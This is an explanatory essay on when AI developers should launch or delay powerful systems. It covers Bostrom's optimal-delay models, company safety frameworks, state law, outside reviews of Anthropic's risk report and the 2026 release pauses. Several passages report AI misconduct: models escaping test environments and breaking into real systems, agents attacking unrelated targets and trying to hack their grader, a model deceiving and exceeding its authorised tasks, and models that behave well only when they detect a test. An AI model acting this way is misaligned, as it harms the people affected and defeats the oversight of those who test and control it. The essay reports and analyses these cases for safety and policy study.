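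In a more detailed model, safety research advances fastest just after the system becomes available, because researchers can then study the system itself. In one scenario, they lower the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for five years after that. The best pause is then 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 20%. Bostrom sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers would move quickly until they had the system, then pause before deploying it widely.

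He finally adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The developer begins with no idea whether that risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. The best plan is then a rule for responding to test results instead of a fixed launch date. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years after the system becomes available, and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the launch forward by about two years but slightly raises the risk.

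### The impersonal version

Damon Binder had published an impersonal model of the same choice in 2021. As Bostrom describes it, waiting exposes humanity to a background risk of extinction from other causes, while launching exposes it to a one-off risk from superintelligence. Let *λ* be the background risk per year and *s* the probability that a launch would go well. Humanity's chance of surviving is highest if it launches when *s* is growing at a proportional rate of *λ* a year. If *s* is growing faster than that, waiting another year raises that chance.

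If research lowers the risk from superintelligence at a steady rate *r*, this condition means launching when the risk falls to *λ* / (*λ* + *r*). The formula is almost the same as Bostrom's, but it uses the background risk of extinction instead of the individual's risk of death. The table applies both formulas to a starting risk of 10% that falls by 10% a year.

| Danger that superintelligence would remove | Yearly risk | Launch when the AI risk reaches | Best delay |
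|---|---|---|---|
| Death of each existing person | 2.5% | 19% | None |
| Extinction, if other causes add 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 0.9% | 22 years |
| Extinction from natural causes only | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 88 years |

The same facts about AI can therefore support launching today or waiting until almost everyone now alive has died. The case for the longer delays depends on safety research making steady progress for decades, and Bostrom doubts that it will.

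An impersonal view can sometimes favour going faster. Bostrom cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner suggesting that humanity is in a dangerous period, able to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten this period and raise the chance of long-run survival, even if it increased the risk for a while.

### Growth against extinction

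The economist Charles Jones models the benefits of AI as higher incomes. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) explains a simplified version of his model for non-economists, in which society decides how many years to leave AI switched on. Incomes grow unusually fast during those years, but each year carries a fixed risk of extinction. Growth stops once society switches AI off.

Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and adds a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that people currently value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile if 10% more consumption is worth more than a 1% chance of losing everything, which is true until people value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

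In Jones's analysis, how much extinction risk society should accept from AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should use AI for 40 years and accept a total extinction risk of 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much wellbeing as the last, society should stop after about four and a half years, at a risk of about 4%. Jones also finds that society should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes.

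In Jones's society, switching AI off makes all later generations poorer, so a longer future increases the losses from both stopping and extinction. A very long future therefore does not make this society as cautious as Bostrom's 2003 calculation would suggest. In that calculation, humanity still gets the benefits of technology after the delay. The length of the future strongly favours waiting only if people can have roughly the same benefits later.

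### A six-week delay

Suppose a superintelligent system is ready, people have 40 years left on average, and launching today would carry a 10% risk of killing everyone. If people would live another 1,400 years on average after a successful launch, launching today would give the average person an expected 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 more years. In Bostrom's basic model, about 0.29% of people would die during a six-week delay and miss the chance of a much longer life, which lowers average expected life by 3.6 years. The six weeks of ordinary life before the launch add back about 0.1 years. To make up the other 3.5, the delay must lower the risk by 3.5/1,400, or a quarter of a percentage point.

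To drop from 10% to 9.75% in six weeks, the risk must be falling at about 20% a year. At the 70% rate Bostrom assumes for the first months, six weeks would lower the risk by 1.3 percentage points, five times the amount needed.

The model's death toll for such a short delay is too high. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year implies about 23 million deaths worldwide in six weeks, but at 170,000 deaths a day the true number is about 7 million. With that death toll, cutting the risk of catastrophe by about 0.07 percentage points would be enough to justify the delay.

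The next table compares these results with the impersonal ones.

| What counts | Cut in risk that justifies six weeks' delay |
|---|---|
| Existing people, with the model's death rate | 1 in 400 |
| Existing people, with today's death toll | 1 in 1,400 |
| A future of 500 years | 1 in 4,300 |
| A future of a billion years, with other extinction risks of 0.1% a year | 1 in 10,000 |
| A future of a billion years, with no other risks | 1 in 9 billion |

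If engineers expected six weeks of work to lower the risk of catastrophe by one in 5,000, a developer that counted only existing people should launch now. The developer should wait if it also counted people who would live over the next billion years, even allowing for the other dangers.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

According to a footnote in the paper, the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that the launch kills. One reader pointed out that, under the simplest model, it is then worth launching a system that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this horrific. The reader added that Bostrom's gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because it has a 97% chance of killing everyone, whereas the launch that kills 97% of people would leave about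 240 million survivors who could have descendants.

Bostrom answered that the simple model shows when launching would raise life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable, and that his later models include some of what it leaves out. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the expected numbers are the same. The deal would also create extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead.

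Launching at a very high risk of catastrophe can still be optimal in the later models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, life expectancy is highest with a launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. But someone willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of future generations would wait about 22 years, when the risk would be half as high, at 16%. The best launch date is therefore much later if people care even moderately about what happens after they die.

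In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that people care about more than their own wellbeing. Many want humanity to continue, and he guesses that most would refuse even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, but thinks it roughly cancels out, since the young care about their elders and the old about their grandchildren.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. Bostrom's own surgery analogy supports Häggström, because surgeons normally need the patient's consent even when an operation would clearly extend the patient's life, and a company that launched a superintelligence would be putting everyone in the patient's position.

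Häggström suspects that Bostrom has given himself an easy way to disown the paper's conclusions while readers treat them as a case for rushing. Bostrom told other critics that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct on its own, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and that it helps to study one part at a time. He also states in the paper that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. These are reasonable defences of the research, but they mean a developer cannot justify a launch with the paper alone.

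People also disagree about the starting risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. If the risk were 99% and no research could reduce it, Bostrom's model would favour never launching. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges a common argument for high estimates, which is that AI systems with almost any goal will seek power because power would help them achieve it. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. For the argument to work, an AI system would have to care so little about everything else that it would permanently disempower humanity.

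Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and reports that it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. One answer is weak evidence of how a much more capable system would act. His distinction between finding power useful and pursuing it regardless of the consequences is more persuasive, but it shows a gap in the argument without establishing that the risk is low.

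A lower estimate of the risk of catastrophe would matter more on the person-affecting view. At a risk of 1%, Bostrom's basic model favours launching immediately unless safety research is extraordinarily fast. Binder's model would still favour waiting about 66 years, assuming steady progress of 10% a year and only natural extinction risks in the background.

Impersonal reasoning can also lead to recklessness. Hendrycks (2026) argues in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies dream of a universe full of blissful AIs and might gamble with human extinction to create it. Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by their total wellbeing, regardless of who experiences it. Someone who thought a future of happy AIs would be just as good as one with humans would not regard the replacement of humanity as a catastrophe, and so would see little reason to delay a launch to prevent it.

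This conclusion requires great confidence in the AIs' wellbeing. On the 2003 formula, if a future of AIs would be even 1% less valuable than a human one, lowering the probability of replacement by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 100,000 years. The person-affecting view avoids the problem because it gives no weight to creating happy AIs and counts the deaths of everyone alive as a loss. Bostrom's 2026 argument is therefore not an example of what Hendrycks describes, although it too could lead a company to accept a large risk of killing everyone.

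### From one launch to ordinary deployments

Bostrom acknowledges that superintelligence may arrive through many gradual advances and deployments rather than a single launch, but expects the same considerations to apply. The basic comparison also applies to ordinary AI systems, since a delay is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the benefits people lose by waiting. But his numbers assume that success would give everyone more than a thousand extra years of life, so they don't apply to these systems.

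For example, suppose a new model would save 1,000 lives a year by giving better medical advice. With about 8 billion people alive, a year of use would justify adding at most a one-in-8-million chance of extinction, even if only existing people count. A six-week delay would mean about 115 more deaths, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about one in 70 million. If the developer claimed some of the much larger benefits of superintelligence because the release brings it closer, it would also have to count the same share of the risk from superintelligence.

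In Bostrom's model, a failed launch is also final. In practice, most companies can restrict or withdraw a product, and they learn about its faults from the people who use it, so a small release may make a system safer more quickly than keeping it in the laboratory. This doesn't work for a system whose weights anyone can download, because the company can't withdraw them.

No single company controls when a technology arrives. If a rival releases a similar system on schedule, the public loses little from one company's delay, but the delay also does little to reduce the risk. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He estimates that any current lead is only a few months. Governments could impose longer pauses, but these might push development into military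 programmes or less cooperative countries, or become permanent.

A hospital's delay would have no noticeable effect on when superintelligence arrives, so whether it should wait depends on what it could learn about the scan reader. If the tool would save ten patients a year, delaying its use for a six-week trial would lead to about 1.2 additional deaths. The trial would be worthwhile if, for instance, it had a 10% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise kill more than 12 patients, and the hospital would act on the result.

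## How AI companies turn catastrophic risk into release decisions

Models of optimal delay need a probability of catastrophe, and AI companies have no reliable way to calculate one for a new AI system. The leading companies instead test narrower questions, such as whether a system would help someone make a biological weapon. They publish these questions, and how they intend to respond to the answers, in frontier safety frameworks ("frontier" refers to the most capable models). Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

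### From a worry to a test

Engineered pandemics are a standard longtermist worry because one could, in principle, kill everyone. A company can get from that worry to a decision about a particular model in five steps:

1. It works out how a model could contribute to the catastrophe, for example by guiding someone with basic scientific training through the production of a known virus.
2. It tests for that capability. In an uplift trial, one group of volunteers attempts parts of the work with the model's help, and another group attempts them with only the internet.
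3. It compares the result with a threshold, above which it treats the model as dangerous.
4. It adds the safeguards that its framework requires above the threshold. Examples are classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.
5. It judges whether the safeguards are good enough, then releases the model, restricts it or holds it back.

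Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites worrying results in uplift trials as one reason for the strong biological safeguards on the company's models. He was replying to a critic, and Mowshowitz (2026) reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

A trial can show whether volunteers do better with the model, and the result doesn't depend on how many people will live in the next million years. The company therefore avoids much of the uncertainty that the hospital committee could not resolve. But the company looks only for the dangers on its list, which cannot include outcomes nobody has thought of. The list also tends to omit harms that many adopters cause together, such as a gradual loss of human influence, because a test of one model would not reveal them.

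The major frameworks also cover a model's ability to automate AI research. Although this ability does no harm by itself, companies track it because models that build their own successors could become more powerful faster than people learn to control them. Worries about humanity's future as a whole played a larger role in its inclusion than in that of the other capabilities usually covered.

### Allowances for benefits and rivals

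Anthropic's first framework set capability levels and the safeguards each required, and the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. *PC Gamer* reported that Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, reasoning that a pause achieves little if everyone else carries on. *Time* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic instead promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it both was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July puts its recommendations for the whole industry in a separate section and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

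OpenAI's equivalent is its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, and Google DeepMind's is its *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in February and September 2025. The table compares the conditions and allowances in these documents.

| Company | Condition for releasing a model with dangerous capabilities | Allowance for rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company's own judgment, supported by regular risk reports | It promises to delay development only if it is ahead and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant |
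| OpenAI | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | It may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | A safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable | Its adoption of its own measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

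Words such as "sufficiently" and "acceptable" in a company's framework set no numerical limit on risk, so the company can weigh benefits against it. If it expects a model to save many lives, it can accept more risk from that model without breaking the framework.

The allowances for rivals rest on a sensible point about marginal risk. Withholding a model prevents little harm if anyone can already get the same dangerous help from another company's model. OpenAI also set conditions for itself. Before lowering its requirements, it must announce the change and conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But as with the hospitals that stopped checking their software, ten companies could relax their safeguards one after another, each judging correctly that its own change added little risk, and the total increase could still be large.

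Anthropic had made a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised the company for abandoning that commitment. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when tests are new and unreliable, but it makes the framework less useful for predicting what the company will do when a delay becomes expensive.

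### Deaths and dollars in state law

GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

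- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The New York legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, but amendments brought it close to California's law. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

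| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Ban on dangerous releases | None | No release that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |

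The original New York bill had a higher threshold for deaths than SB 53, but it would have affected releases more because it banned some of them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. This makes their promises enforceable, but also gives them a reason to promise less. Calvin accuses Anthropic of promising less by writing a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy.

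Thresholds like these don't require longtermist premises. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing an attack that kills 1,000 people, and a safeguard that costs $100 million a year would remove the danger. The safeguard would save an expected ten lives a year, at $10 million each. US transport officials value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so the safeguard would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test that ignored future generations. OpenAI's framework sets a higher threshold for severe harm, at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but the same reasoning applies.

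A strong longtermist would find the legal definitions badly matched to what is at stake. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future population, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives, compared with ten for the attack. The law clearly covers the attack, but a court might decide that a one-in-a-million chance was not "material". The words "foreseeable and material" therefore protect developers from arguments based on tiny probabilities, which is one practical answer to fanaticism. The law's single-incident requirement excludes harms that build up slowly, including Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, unless they end in an event that meets the definition.

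The thresholds can still serve a longtermist's aims when small and large disasters have the same causes. A classifier that blocks requests for help with a virus works the same way whether the virus would kill 50 people or everyone.

### What outside reviewers could confirm

A threshold is useful only if the company can tell when a model has crossed it. For some dangers it can't rely on a single test, because a model with harmful aims might behave well whenever it detected a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) therefore assesses misalignment with a series of claims: that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that their known faults do little expected harm, that severe unknown misalignment is unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe if one of the earlier claims were wrong. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognise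 tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their capabilities might change suddenly as they grow.

A blog post on the same document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that a gap in one of its classifier safeguards had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Its best tests of whether models could automate AI research had become saturated, meaning that models scored too highly for the tests to distinguish between them.

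METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the misalignment assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training worked. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

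Their agreement therefore gives little reassurance about the next model. The argument from limited capability stops applying as models improve, and safeguards and training would then have to prevent a catastrophe. The review was also fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

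METR had better access when it examined the automation of AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. Even with good access, outside experts could not say for certain whether a model had crossed the threshold months earlier.

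Ratings such as "low" also cover a very wide range of probabilities. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive means 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-1,000 chance means 8 million. In the earlier example, saving 1,000 lives a year through medical advice would justify at most a one-in-8-million chance, even if only existing people count. Evidence of the kind METR reviewed cannot show that a risk is that small, but it can show that a company has missed a fault in its safeguards or that its tests no longer work. Either is a good reason to delay a release, whatever the exact probability.

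### The deployment problem

A cautious company could know everything about its own model and still not know when to release it, because the right time also depends on what other developers do. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, uses the term "deployment problem" for the question of how and when to build and deploy powerful AI without knowing how safe it will be or how close others are to deploying their own.

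Karnofsky imagines a company, Magma, that could build transformative AI within a year. If Magma goes ahead, its own system might have harmful aims and disempower humanity, which he calls action risk. If it holds back, a less careful developer might build such a system instead, which he calls inaction risk. How long Magma should spend on safety depends on its lead, which in this scenario is more than six months but less than two years.

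A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) uses rough numbers to explain why Anthropic might reasonably refuse to stop alone. If the chance of a good outcome were 80% with Anthropic building superintelligence first and 60% with anyone else doing so, stopping permanently would lower that chance by 20 percentage points.

The numbers can also be used to assess a limited delay. Let *c* be the chance of success if the company waits and still finishes first, and *q* the probability that waiting lets a less careful rival overtake it. Waiting is better than going ahead now if

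(1 − *q*) × *c* + *q* × 0.6 > 0.8.

If the delay would raise the company's own chance of success to 85%, waiting is better as long as *q* is below 20%. If the delay would raise that chance to 90%, *q* can be as high as 33%. The company therefore has to estimate both how much the extra time would help and how close its rivals are, and rivals keep much of the relevant information secret.

The result also depends on the company's belief that it is more careful than everyone else. If a rival had the same 80% chance of success, any useful delay would be worthwhile, no matter how likely the rival was to overtake the company. Every developer has a commercial reason to believe it is more careful than its rivals, so a board should want outside evidence before relying on this belief.

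Karnofsky suggests ways to make the choice less stark. Magma could improve its security, make agreements with other developers to reduce the pressure to race, and share its research on making AI safe more freely than its research on making AI powerful. He also imagines an organisation, anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed international agency, that would monitor AI projects and act against dangerous ones. This would reduce uncertainty about rivals and the chance that a careful company loses its lead to a careless one.

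In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei responds to the problem with a "race to the top". He argues that a company at the frontier can get others to copy its safety practices, partly because they compete for the same staff, but accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the strategy also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence, and he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. If he is right about the standards, copying them does not make up for the added speed.

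### Models that only the company uses

A model can do harm before its developer releases it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that models from several companies escaped from internal test environments during the summer of 2026, and some broke into real computer systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes a group of OpenAI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The incident, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, injured no one and did little economic damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

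Companies also use new models to build the next ones. In July 2026, Anthropic had not released its most capable model. If such a model helps produce much more powerful successors, a rule that applies only to public releases would come too late.

Some rules also cover internal use. Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal deployments in September 2025. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Anthropic's August report describes the company's review before internal deployment, but Calvin complains that the separate compliance framework contains nothing binding on internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to address the risks of internal use in their frameworks and send summaries of their assessments to a state agency, but they don't need the state's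 permission to proceed.

Amodei has proposed a more specific rule, under which a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Two analyses use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how much delay such a rule would cause. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the delays to AI that could fully automate AI research and to AI that could do nearly all office work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

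| Length of wait | AI research fully automated | Nearly all office work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later (60–90 days' wait) | 3.5–5 months later (60–90 days' wait) | 126 days later |

The wait would delay superintelligence by more than its own length. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is not even longer because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but these estimates suggest that his proposed wait would provide a few months. The estimates also depend on the rule staying in place throughout the period of rapid progress, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

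### The decisions of autumn 2026

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain. The problems included more deception and difficulty in staying within authorised tasks. These are product faults as well as possible signs of a dangerous system. A business that pays for an AI agent does not want it to lie or exceed its instructions, and a company that knowingly sold such an agent would risk being sued. OpenAI could have made the same decision by considering only its customers and its legal liability.

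On 9 November Anthropic again released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Fable's stronger safeguards address dangers that could, at their worst, threaten humanity's survival, but they also protect people from ordinary hacking and smaller attacks. With two versions, a laboratory with a legitimate need doesn't lose the model's benefits because a terrorist might misuse it. The arrangement serves Anthropic's commercial interest as well as safety, because the company can sell Mythos to customers whom the public version would frustrate.

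By the end of the month, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. In a passage Johnson quotes, Amodei explains that the company's classifiers against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models, and that the pause delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. Safety and revenue conflict here, at least in the short run. But even a company that cared only about the next few years would have good reasons to hold back a model that criminals could easily misuse. Amodei wants existing liability law to stay in force alongside new regulation, so that companies remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

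Ordinary product safety explains Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model, which does not exist yet, least well. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January or later. According to Amodei, no incident prompted the delay. Its main purpose is to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and Anthropic may extend it if it is not satisfied by January.

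Competition limits how much the company will slow down. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had reached a natural gap between training runs and would use its computers for later stages of training in the meantime. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, although another commenter thought an employee would probably expose a false public statement.

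Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement. It wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one.

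The delay can still be useful even though the postponement is short, because Anthropic said it aimed to finish particular work before training, and six weeks of security work may be worth more than a three-day postponement. The security work also has commercial value, since a thief who copied the weights would get an expensive product for free.

Amodei's public reasons for caution are mostly about dangers in the next few years, such as losing control of AI, cyberattacks, biological weapons and economic disruption. He also writes about the diseases that AI might cure if all goes well. A longtermist could accept all of these reasons and add the interests of later generations, which would strengthen the case for the delay. But the case does not depend on those interests. On the assumptions of the earlier six-week example, with today's death toll, a three-day delay would be worthwhile for people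 already alive if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about one in 20,000.

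## Decision rules that do not need long-range forecasts

Anthropic could justify its six-week delay without predicting anything beyond the next few years. Philosophers and policy analysts have developed several rules for making decisions without knowing how they will affect the distant future.

### Heuristics

A heuristic is a simple rule that uses only part of the available information. For example, someone who has heard of only one of two tennis players will do quite well by predicting that this player will win. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) defends such rules for people who believe that most of an option's expected value usually lies in its long-run effects.

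That belief creates two problems in everyday life. People who are clueless about long-run effects cannot tell which option is better, so they are paralysed. The belief also demands too much, because even deciding when to get up would require a model of civilisation's future, which would take years to build.

Thorstad and Mogensen reject several quick solutions. Gathering more evidence takes even more effort, and its own long-run effects are just as unclear. Acting on a best guess makes the decision depend on differences that nobody can judge, such as that between a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of preventing a catastrophe by getting up early and a 10⁻¹⁴ chance by sleeping in. A rule that permits any act that is best on some reasonable set of probabilities permits far too much, including spending the day poisoning pigeons in the park.

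They instead separate the question of what to do from the question of how to decide. Suppose an investor buys the shares with the highest expected return because mysterious voices told him to. He has chosen the best option, but he decided irrationally. People can also know which way of deciding is sensible without knowing which option is best. Someone giving away $1 billion should build detailed models of long-run effects. Someone giving $500 should pass the decision to a larger organisation or roughly compare a few options, and someone deciding when to get up should think only about the short term.

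On this account, ignoring long-run effects makes more sense when they are hard to predict, when analysing them is expensive, and when little is at stake. It also makes more sense when a long-run model would need many variables, unsupported assumptions and estimated inputs, and when nobody can test it against real outcomes. Such a model can be less accurate than a simple one even if the extra analysis costs nothing, because

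expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance.

Bias is a tendency to predict too high or too low, and variance is how much the predictions change when analysts fit the model to new data. For example, adding the driver's weight to a model of how long cars last barely reduces the bias but increases the variance.

Suppose that scan readers typically have a long-run effect of about two lives saved or lost, and that a hospital's forecasts of this effect are typically wrong by about 100 lives. Ignoring the long run gives an average squared error of 4, while taking the forecast at face value raises it to 10,000. The best possible adjustment, given by Gabaix and Laibson's formula, shrinks the forecast almost to zero and lowers the error only from 4 to 3.998, so the hospital loses almost no accuracy by leaving the forecast out.

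A longtermist who defends the hospital's use of heuristics should rely mainly on the difficulty of prediction rather than on low stakes. If long-run effects dominate, the hospital's choice might matter as much as the billionaire's. Heuristics offer little help to a company at the frontier of AI, because it has, like the billionaire, the resources for a detailed analysis and good reason to think its choice matters.

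### Robust satisficing

In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) recommend robust satisficing, which means deciding what outcome would be good enough and choosing the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. Policy analysts use this approach under deep uncertainty, when they can list several plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine the version in Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND. In 2000 Lempert and David Robalino used it to ask whether governments should add subsidies for clean technology to a carbon tax:

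1. They built a computer model of how people's energy choices affect the economy and the climate.
2. They chose three policies to compare: a tax, a subsidy, and both together.
3. They set a plausible range for each uncertain input and selected 1,611 combinations to represent the rest.
4. They measured each policy's regret in these futures, meaning how much worse it did than the best policy available.
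5. They searched the full range of inputs for futures in which the recommended policy would fail.

A developer could do a much smaller version by hand. The table gives invented figures for the lives a new model would save in its first year, minus any deaths it causes.

| Option | Little misuse | Widespread misuse | A major attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 1,000 | 500 | −1,500 |
| Release with restrictions | 600 | 400 | 100 |
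| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If saving 50 lives is good enough, the restricted release succeeds in all three futures, publishing succeeds in two, and holding back succeeds in none. The developer should therefore restrict the model. To maximise expected value, the developer would also need a probability for each future. If these were 80%, 15% and 5%, publishing would save 800 lives on average and the restricted release only 545. If they were 60%, 15% and 25%, the restricted release would save 445 and publishing only 300. Robust satisficing doesn't require the developer to decide which probabilities are right, but if the first set is correct, the restricted release saves 255 fewer lives on average than publishing.

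The result depends on what counts as good enough. With a threshold of 450 lives, publishing meets it in two futures and the restricted release in only one. A developer could therefore get the answer it wanted by choosing the threshold after comparing the outcomes.

Lempert and colleagues usually define success as low regret, which creates another problem. If a regret of up to 500 lives is acceptable, the restricted release again succeeds in every future. Now add a more powerful model that would save 1,300 lives in the first future and 1,000 in the second but kill 5,000 people in the third. The restricted release now succeeds only in the third future, while publishing the original model still succeeds in two. Adding a reckless option has made publishing look better than restricting, although neither has changed. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold. They add that an outcome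 can be catastrophic even when no better one was available.

They also explain why the rule counts the cases where an option is good enough rather than those where it is best. Suppose a restricted release is best on 60% of the reasonable sets of probabilities and publishing is best on 40%. If the developer lists two nearly identical restricted releases, each might be best on 30%, and publishing would win. Elections have the same problem when similar candidates split the vote, and letting voters approve of more than one candidate largely removes it.

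A more basic objection is that counting futures treats each one as equally likely, which brings probabilities back in. If an analyst split "a major attack" into biological, chemical and cyber attacks, publishing would succeed in two futures out of five instead of two out of three. Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible answer for analysts who count sets of probabilities, since none of the sets has to be the true one. They find the objection harder to answer for futures, because exactly one future will happen. The objection does not affect an option that succeeds in every listed future, as the restricted release does here.

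The list can still omit the future that matters most. It also covers only one year, and nobody could reliably extend it to the next million years. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the methods are too new for anyone to have observed their long-run results.

### Precaution

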